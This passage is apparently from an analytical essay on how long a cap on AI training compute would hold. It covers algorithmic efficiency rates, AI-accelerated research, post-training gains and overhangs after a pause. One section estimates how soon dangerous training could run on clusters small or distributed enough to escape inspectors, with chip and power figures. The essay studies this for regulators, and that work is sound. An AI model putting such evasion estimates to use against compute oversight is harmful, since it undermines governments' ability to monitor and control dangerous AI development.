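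Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures showing that companies find AI increasingly useful in research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those made by people. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4× and 2×.

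AI systems also still have clear weaknesses as researchers. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. METR tested how well agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive. But making small training runs more efficient is the kind of research that would matter most under a low cap.

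Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration if human labour and training compute stayed fixed. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute. If r is 1, getting that increase in effective compute from better methods takes about 15 per cent more research effort. In that case, the acceleration sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher adds at least 15 per cent to research effort.

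Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that engineers report is correct, that is about 9 per cent per point. The loop would have needed a gain of roughly tenfold to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is not yet strong enough. They regard fourfold as very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only one of the inputs to research.

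Their conclusion depends on r, though. If r were 2.1, as Ho's 10× a year implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a true fourfold gain would already exceed it. If scale-dependence cut r to 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent. The smaller gains in METR's survey would amount to 2 to 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold in every case. The gain per point is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that AI has not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

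A loop that can't sustain itself would still make a cap less effective. In the earlier illustration of a compute freeze, with θ at 1, a field that had been improving threefold a year gained 4.3× in three years and 12× in ten. If AI also adds research effort at 9 per cent a point, three fifths of the threshold, and λ is also 1, the same equation gives about 8× in three years and nearly 70× in ten. These figures are closer to an upper estimate for a loop of that strength, because they assume that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold the AI researchers back.

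### A cap at today's level and a lower one

If a regulator capped training runs at the size of today's largest, the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems would continue from its current strength. The first efficiency gain after the cap would let developers train a better AI researcher than any now running. They could also continue the large training runs in which scale-dependent methods save the most compute.

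The largest training runs of 2025 used hundreds of times more compute than a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. Training efficiency would have to improve by a similar factor before a new model under the cap could match the models those runs produced. Until then, research would improve the capped models without producing AI systems that are better at research than the existing ones. More efficient inference would still let the same chips run more copies of existing models, but the tasks those models can't do would remain a bottleneck. Distillation could close part of the gap between capped and existing models sooner. A rule that covered only initial training would do less to delay better AI researchers, because developers could keep improving today's large models through post-training.

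However, a lower cap would not make existing models worse at research. The systems that lead a quarter of Anthropic's work could continue to do so unless the rules also restricted their use. A lower cap could even ease the shortage of experiments. If a regulator cut the permitted training run tenfold but let developers keep their chips, developers could run ten times as many experiments at the full permitted size. A low cap therefore protects mainly by keeping new models well below today's best, and existing AI systems could help close that gap from the first day of the halt.

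## How long would a fixed cap keep dangerous systems out?

A cap on training compute fails once a developer can train a dangerous system within it. How soon that happens depends on how far the cap is below the compute needed to train such a system and on how fast that amount falls.

### The holding time

Let D be the training compute that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, K the cap, and g the yearly efficiency factor. If g is 3, the compute needed falls to a third each year. After t years, a dangerous system needs D/g^t. The cap fails at the time T when this has fallen to K:

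D / g^T = K

Rearranging gives g^T = D/K, and taking logarithms gives the holding time:

T = ln(D/K) / ln(g)

D/K is the cap's margin. A margin of 10 means that a dangerous system would need ten times the permitted compute on the day the cap takes effect.

| Yearly factor g | What the rate describes | Holding time, margin of 10 | Holding time, margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Better data and methods in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 5.1 years | 15.3 years |
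| 1.78× | A 10× rate that a halt has slowed to a quarter | 4.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | Ho's guess for all training, including post-training | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 60× | Catching up with existing models | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The 1.78× row assumes that a halt slows progress in two ways. Developers lose the gains that come only with growing training runs, and researchers have less compute for experiments than they would have had otherwise. Rough estimates suggest that each effect might halve the growth rate, which is the logarithm of g. Together they would quarter it, reducing g from 10 to 10^(1/4), or about 1.78. If only one effect occurred, g would be about 3.2 and the cap would hold for 2 or 6 years.

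Because T depends on the logarithm of the margin, even a drastic cut in the cap adds limited time. Lowering K tenfold adds about two years if efficiency grows 3× a year, one year at 10×, and seven months at 60×. Halving the growth rate doubles the holding time whatever the margin, so slowing research adds more time when the margin is already large.

### How large the margin might be

The two margins in the table correspond roughly to two kinds of cap. If Barnett is right that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, the largest training runs so far fell short of the danger level, D. The largest runs of 2025 used hundreds of times more than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at 10^24 FLOP would probably start with a large margin. A margin of 1,000 would put D only a few times above those runs. This reasoning weakens as methods improve, because a run of the same size would now produce a better model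 than in 2025.

A cap at the size of today's largest run offers no such assurance. A dangerous system might need ten times as much compute, or only twice as much. If it needed twice as much, the cap would keep it out for less than eight months with algorithmic efficiency improving 3× a year, and less than four months at 10× a year.

D could also be below K already. The formula then gives a negative holding time, and the cap would not keep dangerous systems out. D could be below K even if every existing model is safe, because it may be that nobody has yet combined the best current methods in a training run of the permitted size.

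Since nobody knows D, a regulator can't calculate when a cap will fail. Suppose the regulator thinks D is between K and 1,000 times K, with each factor of ten equally likely. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the cap has a one-in-three chance of failing in the first year. At 3× a year, the chance is about one in six. A low cap reduces this early risk mainly by making it less likely that D is close to K.

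### Which rates are credible

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers developers who were matching earlier models and could learn from them. Its 60× rate doesn't describe how soon someone could build the first dangerous system, because if a halt is working, there is no dangerous model to learn from.

Catch-up rates would matter if a state broke the rules and trained a dangerous system. If it used 1,000 times the permitted compute and other developers could study the result, they could reproduce it within the cap after 1.7 years at a catch-up rate of 60× a year, or after 2.3 years at 20×, Scher's overall estimate. They would probably need longer if the state kept its model secret. Access to models already varies among companies, and Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

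The 1.57× rate may be too low for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the largest run in the experiment behind that rate used 1/100,000 as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a 3,360-fold gain for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2.1× a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, derives a similar rate of 2.23× from the same experiments for runs of 10^23 FLOP. At these rates, a cap would hold for about three years with a margin of 10 and about nine years with a margin of 1,000.

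Those figures leave out post-training and depend on a long extrapolation from small training runs. Most of the gain also comes from the Transformer, which developers already use. The next decade might bring no comparable advance, or it might bring a better one.

For a capability no model has reached, efficiency gains of about 1.5× to 10× a year seem credible. A cap with a margin of 10 would then hold for one to six years, and a cap with a margin of 1,000 for three to seventeen. The shorter times are more likely if post-training keeps improving quickly, and the longer ones if most gains depend on larger training runs.

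Barnett writes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. That is true if the margin is small, or if the compute needed for new capabilities falls as fast as the compute needed for existing ones. With a margin of 1,000, a compute cap alone would probably work for years.

### If the rate changes during the halt

The formula assumes that g stays constant. In the earlier illustration of a compute freeze, ideas get harder to find and efficiency rises by only a fixed amount each year. A field that had been improving threefold a year would then take about 8 years to achieve a tenfold gain and about 900 years to achieve a thousandfold gain. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how long a large margin could last if progress slowed in this way.

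AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. In the accelerating case from Chan and colleagues, where r is about 1.4, efficiency reaches 10 times its starting level after about 11 months and 1,000 times its starting level about six months later. Cutting the cap a hundredfold, to raise the margin from 10 to 1,000, would therefore gain a regulator only about six months.

Which of these cases applies matters more than any row of the table. Historical rates are little help in deciding that, because they come from a period when compute was growing and people did nearly all the research.

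### The permitted run becomes dangerous

Barnett describes two ways efficiency gains undo a cap. In one, a developer working openly in a monitored data centre could train a dangerous system without exceeding the permitted compute. The regulator would have to lower the cap before this became possible.

Ho and colleagues provide a rough measure of how capable permitted models could become. Their estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year has a range of 0.1 to 0.5. They also relate their scale to METR's time horizons:

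time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.3 units therefore roughly triples the time horizon. If a model trained at the cap could complete tasks that take a person two hours, a model trained with the same compute three years later could complete tasks of about 55 hours. At the lower estimate of 0.1 units a year, the horizon would reach only about six hours.

This calculation assumes that the relation holds for longer tasks and that progress doesn't slow once training runs stop growing. It also can't be used to determine which time horizon would be dangerous. But it does show that a fixed cap doesn't stop capability from rising, even while developers comply with it.

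### The dangerous run becomes small enough to hide

Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, eventually to a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which efficiency triples each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

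Hardware also gets cheaper, with computing power per dollar improving about 1.3× a year according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart. Combined with efficiency gains of 3× a year, this cuts the hardware cost of training a given capability 3.9-fold a year, or about 15-fold in two years. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Two years later, at this rate, enough hardware to train the same capability would cost about $20 million. Cheaper chips don't help a developer stay within a cap counted in operations, but they let more people afford a cluster that could exceed it.

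The largest cluster that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s. Cutting a requirement of 10,000 chips to 16 would need a 625-fold efficiency gain, which would take almost six years at 3× a year and less than three at 10×.

A developer willing to let a training run last a year could use such a cluster sooner. At 30 per cent of its rated speed, the cluster would perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, less than a sixth of the 10^24 FLOP that the agreement would permit in a monitored facility. Once a permitted run could produce a dangerous system, efficiency would have to improve only another 6.7-fold before a hidden cluster could produce one in a year. That would take about 1.7 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or about ten months if it improved 10× a year.

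Lowering the cap on permitted runs would not prevent this, because people operating a hidden cluster would not seek permission. The regulator would have to reduce the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored, which would mean finding and inspecting many more sites. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous system, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

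Several small clusters in different places could also train one model together by exchanging data over a network, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Even if the division raised the cost by 30 per cent, a state determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. They judge that a state could probably hide a site of that size.

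AI chips' performance per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year. If the compute needed to train a given capability falls threefold a year, the power needed falls 4.8-fold a year. After two years, a training run that had needed 6 megawatts would need about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly what 240 homes use. Inspectors would have little chance of finding it from its electricity use.

Scher and Thiergart note, however, that developers with the most compute also benefit from better methods, so they may continue to have the most capable models. Watching the largest clusters might therefore be enough for a regulator concerned only with the best systems at any time. But a cap is meant to prevent a fixed level of danger, and a system that can cause a catastrophe is still dangerous when someone else has a better one.

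A government can lower a cap, but it can't undo what researchers have learned about training models efficiently. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He considers failures of chip monitoring reversible, since inspectors can find better methods or switch the chips off. Delaying a halt therefore has a lasting effect, because a tenfold improvement in efficiency before it begins would leave the same cap with a tenth of the margin at the start.

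### What developers can add after training

A limit on training compute has little effect on improvements that need hardly any training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply to a model after its initial training. They used published results to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The estimate was more than 5× for most of the techniques and more than 20× for some. Any extra training typically took less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

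| Technique | Gain equivalent to more training compute | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20× on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Running a model as an agent that tests and revises its own code | More than 10× on a programming test | None | About 80× |
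| Generating 100 solutions and choosing the best | More than 26× on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200× |

Developers fine-tuned a copy of the model to judge whether a solution was correct, then submitted whichever of 100 solutions the copy rated highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did better on school maths problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without it, although the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train.

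These results are now old, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures. They ran no experiments of their own, and one of their formulas gave an implausible gain of more than a million-fold on a maths benchmark. Many techniques, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, also help only with certain tasks, whereas more training usually makes a model better at everything.

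Some techniques also work only in fairly large models, so a low cap might make them less useful. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how the gains change with training compute, or how large they could be when developers combine several techniques.

Only improvements that developers find after D is estimated affect the holding time, because D already includes today's methods. A one-off improvement worth a factor p shortens T by ln(p)/ln(g). If g is 3 and covers only pre-training, a new technique worth 5× shortens T by about a year and a half, and one worth 10× by about two years. The table's 10× row needs no further subtraction, because Ho's guess already includes post-training.

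### Letting a model think for longer

Reasoning models show how much a single change of this kind can matter. They benefit from both some extra training and more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the combined effect for early reasoning models.

Ho and his co-author fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's older GPT models, then used it to find how much compute an older-style model would have needed to match a reasoning model. On a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 performed as if GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, had received about nine times as much training compute. Across several tests and models, the equivalent increase in training compute ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20 per cent more training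 compute than the models they were compared with.

A comparison of two Claude models suggests that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the total 10× gain, or about 3× each, since gains multiply. A cap on all training would count the small amount of compute used to teach reasoning, but no training cap would count the extra compute used for each answer.

These estimates depend on guesses about which older model developers used to build each reasoning model. They also vary by task, with about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showing essentially no improvement and the largest gains coming in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A dangerous task might benefit more or less than the average test.

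A user can sometimes replace a large amount of training with more computation when running the system. Davidson and colleagues discuss AlphaCode, a programming system that writes many candidate programs and selects among them. A small version that tried a million programs per problem did better than a larger version that tried a thousand and had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. If the same exchange worked for a dangerous task, a user could make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training compute by using a thousand times more compute on each attempt at the task.

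Such an exchange works best when the user can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones. It also becomes expensive, and Barnett points out that if dangerous capabilities require a great deal of inference, they may be achievable only on large clusters, which a halt would already monitor. Governments could then inspect how people use the chips, though that would regulate much more than a cap on training does.

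### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a practical example. Each earlier generation of the GPT series had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. It probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

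GPT-5 was still much more capable than GPT-4.5, scoring 2.65 compared with 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. That difference of 0.56 is about what the best models had been gaining each year. A cap at the size of GPT-4.5's training run would not have prevented this gain.

Epoch AI attributes the improvement mainly to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

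OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments. The smaller run was therefore due more to commercial pressure than to any limit on what larger runs could achieve.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A cap set at three times GPT-4's compute in March 2023 would have allowed those training runs. Some of the models might still not have appeared, because their developers also relied on growing supplies of chips for experiments and may have learned from larger models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute of any larger model that generated data for it. If it should, the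 capability required more compute than the small run used.

The saving from post-training also has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, the two would be equal after eight months. Further increases would then substantially enlarge the whole training run, so a cap would begin to restrict developers again, but only if it counted post-training as well as pre-training.

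GPT-5 also does not show that OpenAI could have made the same progress with less compute overall. The comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A limit on the company's hardware could therefore have slowed GPT-5, even though a limit on its final training run would not have. Developers also kept building data centres faster than they enlarged their training runs, so they had more compute to use whenever larger runs became worthwhile.

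## How large an overhang would a pause build, and would progress jump when it ended?

A company that owns more chips than its largest training run uses can quickly start a larger one. The overhang objection assumes that a pause would put the whole industry in this position, so AI capabilities would jump when the pause ended. The size of the jump would depend on which activity the pause had stopped and whether companies had kept buying chips during it.

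### From spare hardware to withheld capability

The word "overhang" originally had nothing to do with pauses. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examine several AI researchers' argument that cheap computers as powerful as the human brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk on the subject, considers what would follow if either hardware or software were the bottleneck.

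If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level program as soon as they can afford a machine that runs it. The program will take up most of the largest computer available, leaving little capacity for further copies. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Suppose the search lasts ten years after a suitable machine exists, and the price of computation halves every two years. The budget that once covered one copy of the program will then cover 32. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He and Shulman concluded that human-level AI would bring more abrupt change if it came late than if it came early. Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

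*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) used the term "computing overhang" for the same thing and described a scenario in which AI systems soon outnumber people. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, Nick Bostrom gave it as one reason to expect AI to advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, and that a system able to read could quickly absorb the internet's content.

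*Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the series, gives his view that faster hardware progress is probably harmful, partly because a larger overhang would leave people less time to respond.

A commenter on the earlier guide objected that developers would have used these resources already. The commenter argued that a system that reads well has probably learned to do so by reading most of the internet, and that a project that can buy more hardware cheaply has little reason to wait until its program reaches human level. Developers have since trained on vast amounts of online text and spent billions on compute, much as the commenter expected.

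Part of the early idea still applies, because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 1,250 copies of it. This kind of overhang exists whether or not anyone pauses.

In 2018, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* still defined the term as hardware that is available before the powerful software to run on it. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) gave it the newer meaning, capability that a restriction holds back. Developers under a restriction may have chips in reserve (a hardware overhang) or methods they aren't allowed to use (an algorithmic overhang).

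### What a two-year cap holds back

Suppose a regulator caps the largest training run at its current size for two years. Suppose also that frontier training compute would otherwise have grown 5× a year, a little faster than its 4× average since 2010, and that efficiency improves 3× a year with or without the cap.

Without a cap, training compute would grow 25-fold over two years and efficiency 9-fold, so effective compute would grow 225-fold. Under the cap, developers keep using the same amount of training compute but adopt better methods as researchers find them, so effective compute grows 9-fold. When the cap ends, they can gain at most the remaining factor of 25 at once.

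The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 allows a rough estimate of how much a 25× increase would raise capability. With their average slope of 0.168, it would add 0.168 × ln 25, or about 0.54 units. By their formula for METR's time horizons, models could then complete tasks about seven times as long. If the best model trained under the cap could do tasks that take a person two hours, its successor could do tasks that take about 15 hours. The slopes for individual model families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the increase in task length between 4-fold and 11-fold.

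Effective compute would normally have grown 15× a year, so the 25-fold overhang equals about 14 months of progress. The other ten months' worth of progress occurs during the pause.

These figures assume that every efficiency gain works at the capped size, but some gains grow with scale. Method S, from the earlier example, was worth 6.3× at 10^24 FLOP and would be worth about 12× at 25 times that compute. Developers who moved to the larger run would therefore get nearly twice as much from the method, on top of the 25× from the compute itself, and effective compute would jump about 48-fold.

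It follows that the same gain can't both erode a cap and add to the overhang. If a method works in small runs, developers use it during the pause, so it is no longer in reserve at the end. A method that works only in large runs stays in reserve, but it doesn't help anyone build a dangerous system under the cap. With a method like S, part of the gain erodes the cap and the rest adds to the overhang. This is an inference from the definition of effective compute, and no one has measured it.

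Both objections can still apply to the same pause. In the example, better methods erode the cap and chips create the overhang. But a critic who says the 9× gain from methods erodes the cap, and then expects a 225-fold jump when the pause ends, has counted the 9× twice.

A regulator could prevent the erosion by lowering the cap as methods improve. After two years, the permitted run would be a ninth of its original size, and effective compute would not have grown. Lifting the cap would then let effective compute jump by the full 225×, worth about 0.91 units of capability instead of 0.54. Keeping capability fixed for longer therefore makes the overhang larger, at least if chips continue to accumulate.

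### If chip production or research stops instead

Other kinds of halt leave different things unused. The table applies the same growth rates to three such halts. The figures for a stop to chip production are based on the assumption that developers still enlarge their training runs 5-fold over the two years by taking chips from other work and training for longer.

| What stops for two years | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Shortfall from 225× | What could fill the shortfall |
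|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in run size | 1× | 9× | 9× | 25× | Chips built during the pause |
| Chip production | 5× | 9× | 45× | 5× | Chips that factories have yet to make |
| Research | 25× | 1× | 25× | 9× | Methods that nobody has found yet |

A pause that stopped chip production would leave no stockpile of new chips to switch on when it ended. Steve Newman, in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), says the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which would be about an 11-fold increase in two years. After a two-year stop, factories that resumed at their previous output and never expanded would need about eight years to add the missing capacity. If their output grew as fast as before, capacity would follow its old path two years late. Companies might save up money and better chip designs during the stop, and could then build faster. But building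 would still take time, which would give governments some warning that a stock of finished chips would not.

Stopping research leaves no stock of finished methods either, but research could move unusually fast afterwards. This is because, in the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, when θ is 1, the amount added to efficiency each year depends only on how much compute goes into experiments. If efficiency triples each year, it goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, so the third year adds 18.

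Now suppose researchers stop for the first two years while the compute available for experiments keeps growing. Efficiency is still 1 when they return, but the third year again adds 18, so it rises 19× in a year instead of the usual 3×. It ends up at about 70 per cent of what it would have been without the stop. If the compute for experiments was frozen too, efficiency only triples in that year, as it did before the stop.

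The 19× figure is illustrative and probably too high, because it assumes that researchers lose no skill in two years and that more chips make up for the experiments they had no time to run. But it shows that research could catch up quickly after a stop, even if nobody had stored up any methods, as long as enough hardware for experiments was available when work resumed.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

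The 25× in the first example exists only if someone builds the chips while the cap forbids larger training runs. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied overhangs for AI Impacts in 2023, doubted that chip development would continue as before. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so restricting AI would reduce the demand that pays for better chips.

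A cap on run size would leave much of that demand in place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta together own about a third of it, but their frontier labs may get only half of that share. Cloud customers and systems that recommend videos or posts use much of the rest.

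Demand for inference also exceeded supply when Newman wrote in May 2026. He attributes this to agents, which can work for hours on a single request. A software engineer running several of them can use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. Rents for H100s, by then four years old, had been falling as the chips aged but had begun to rise steeply. Newman also cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent of it in 2027. In these conditions, customers would probably use any chips that a cap freed from training.

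Newman's growth figures may be unreliable. He says AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but doubling every seven months would give only about a 170-fold increase. His evidence of a shortage doesn't depend on either figure.

In a longer pause, demand for chips could weaken. An essay published by Epoch AI gives two reasons why spending on chips has so far risen as algorithms improved. Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, because each run produces a better model, and they make AI services cheaper and better, so people buy more of them. A cap on run size would remove only the first reason.

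Spending on chips could fade as well. As a share of GDP, US spending on computing equipment rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, then fell, possibly because most buyers had what they needed. According to the essay, AI spending will follow the same course if models stop at roughly the level of chatbots, and will keep rising if they learn to do many kinds of human work. A pause that froze capability could therefore reduce chip purchases once the market for existing models was full. The two-year cap in the example would not freeze capability, because efficiency gains would keep producing better models to sell.

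Some companies also buy chips for models that don't exist yet, and a pause would give them a reason to cancel their orders. If cancellations halved the growth rate of computing capacity, the stock would grow about 3.3-fold in two years instead of 11-fold. The overhang would be smaller, but a cap on run size alone would be unlikely to eliminate it.

Most of the extra chips would already be in use. When the cap ended, a developer who wanted a much larger training run would have to take chips from paying customers or from experiments. Experiments might be the easier source, since Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer that split its compute similarly could make its next run several times larger without buying more chips, although its other research would suffer.

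### Catching up with the trend or resuming the old pace

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress has an underlying curve that continues during the pause, and developers catch up with it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so every later capability is delayed by the length of the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

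The models make very different predictions for the year after the two-year cap. When the cap ends, effective compute is 9 times its original level. If it then grows at the old rate of 15× a year, it reaches 135 times the original level a year later and remains about 14 months behind the old trend. To rejoin the trend within that year, it would have to grow 375-fold, to 3,375 times the original level, which would take about 2.2 years at the old rate.

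Chip supply makes a complete catch-up in one year difficult. With 11 times as many chips and the same share going to training, a developer could do a run only 11 times larger in the same time. To use 25 times as much compute, it would have to give training a larger share of the chips or let the run last longer. If runs at the cap took three months, the larger run would take about seven months with the same share, compared with more than six years on the original chips. Even a large overhang would therefore turn into better models over some months, as training runs finished.

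The developers would also be using methods that nobody had tried at the new size. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. A mistake like the one Chinchilla corrected would waste months in a run 25 times larger. However, early GPT models grew by more than that, roughly 100-fold at each step, though their developers were free to test intermediate sizes.

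Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. If efficiency improved 3× a year, matching GPT-4's capability with 2018 methods would have taken about 240 times as much compute as with 2023 methods. Money and chips alone would not have produced GPT-4 five years early. Developers coming out of a pause on run size would be better placed than those in 2018, because they would have had two years to improve their methods in smaller runs.

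Catching up also becomes harder because AI progress normally helps produce more AI progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and generate useful data. A pause would weaken these effects, so developers would have less to build on afterwards than if the old trend had continued. Stein-Perlman considers a return to the trend less realistic for this reason. Under a cap on run size, however, companies could still use existing models to do research, so one of these effects would continue.

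If a pause caps the size of training runs but developers keep buying chips, a partial catch-up seems likely when the pause ends. Developers would probably use several times more training compute within a year, but would take longer to return to the old trend, if they ever did. If the pause stops chip production, progress afterward would look more like the second model, at least in hardware.

An overhang would remain unused while the cap held, so it matters only if the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap could end abruptly. It might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress might repeal it.

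### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that history offered a good comparison, but Heninger looked for one. He wanted a technology that had been improving along a clear trend until something external, such as a war or a law, stopped its progress. An important input had to keep improving during the interruption, as chips would during an AI pause. After the interruption, progress had to speed up until it rejoined the old trend.

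He looked through several hundred graphs, mainly from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He concluded that overhangs are at least uncommon, and he knew of no good example.

The nearest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had meanwhile become much better, because air forces and later airlines wanted them. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They nearly reached the old trend before progress stalled again. Heninger suspects that someone would have tried a jet engine sooner in a more important field, because few people were spending money on record attempts.

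Optical cables match the expected pattern more closely, with steady progress, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But that pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Neither case shows what happens when a government restricts a technology and then lifts the restriction.

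Prohibition in the United States is a closer political analogy to a pause, because the government banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933. Heninger found no usable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

He also points to expectations for nuclear power. Construction costs were falling in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper, roughly a return to 1960s costs. Nobody expects reactors to become about a million times cheaper, as they should under the catch-up model, in which progress continues unseen.

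Heninger thinks overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, when American scientists ended their temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and although the investors may return quickly, the skilled people may not.

After Heninger published, a reader suggested the US navy between the world wars as a possible example of an overhang. Treaties had limited battleship building, while aircraft and aircraft carriers kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added 27 during it. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, with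 some wrong by a factor of ten. The United States was also at war and would have built many ships even without the earlier treaties. Heninger allows that something similar to an overhang may have occurred, but he did not change his conclusion.

The survey is better evidence about how often overhangs arise than about what follows a pause. Very few of its hundreds of graphs contain an external stop that later ended completely. The land speed record is one of those few, and it showed rapid catching up. The other graphs mostly suggest that such pauses are rare.

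Another objection, from a reader of the AI Impacts blog, is that AI progress may be limited mainly by compute, which the reader expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. Many other technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops.

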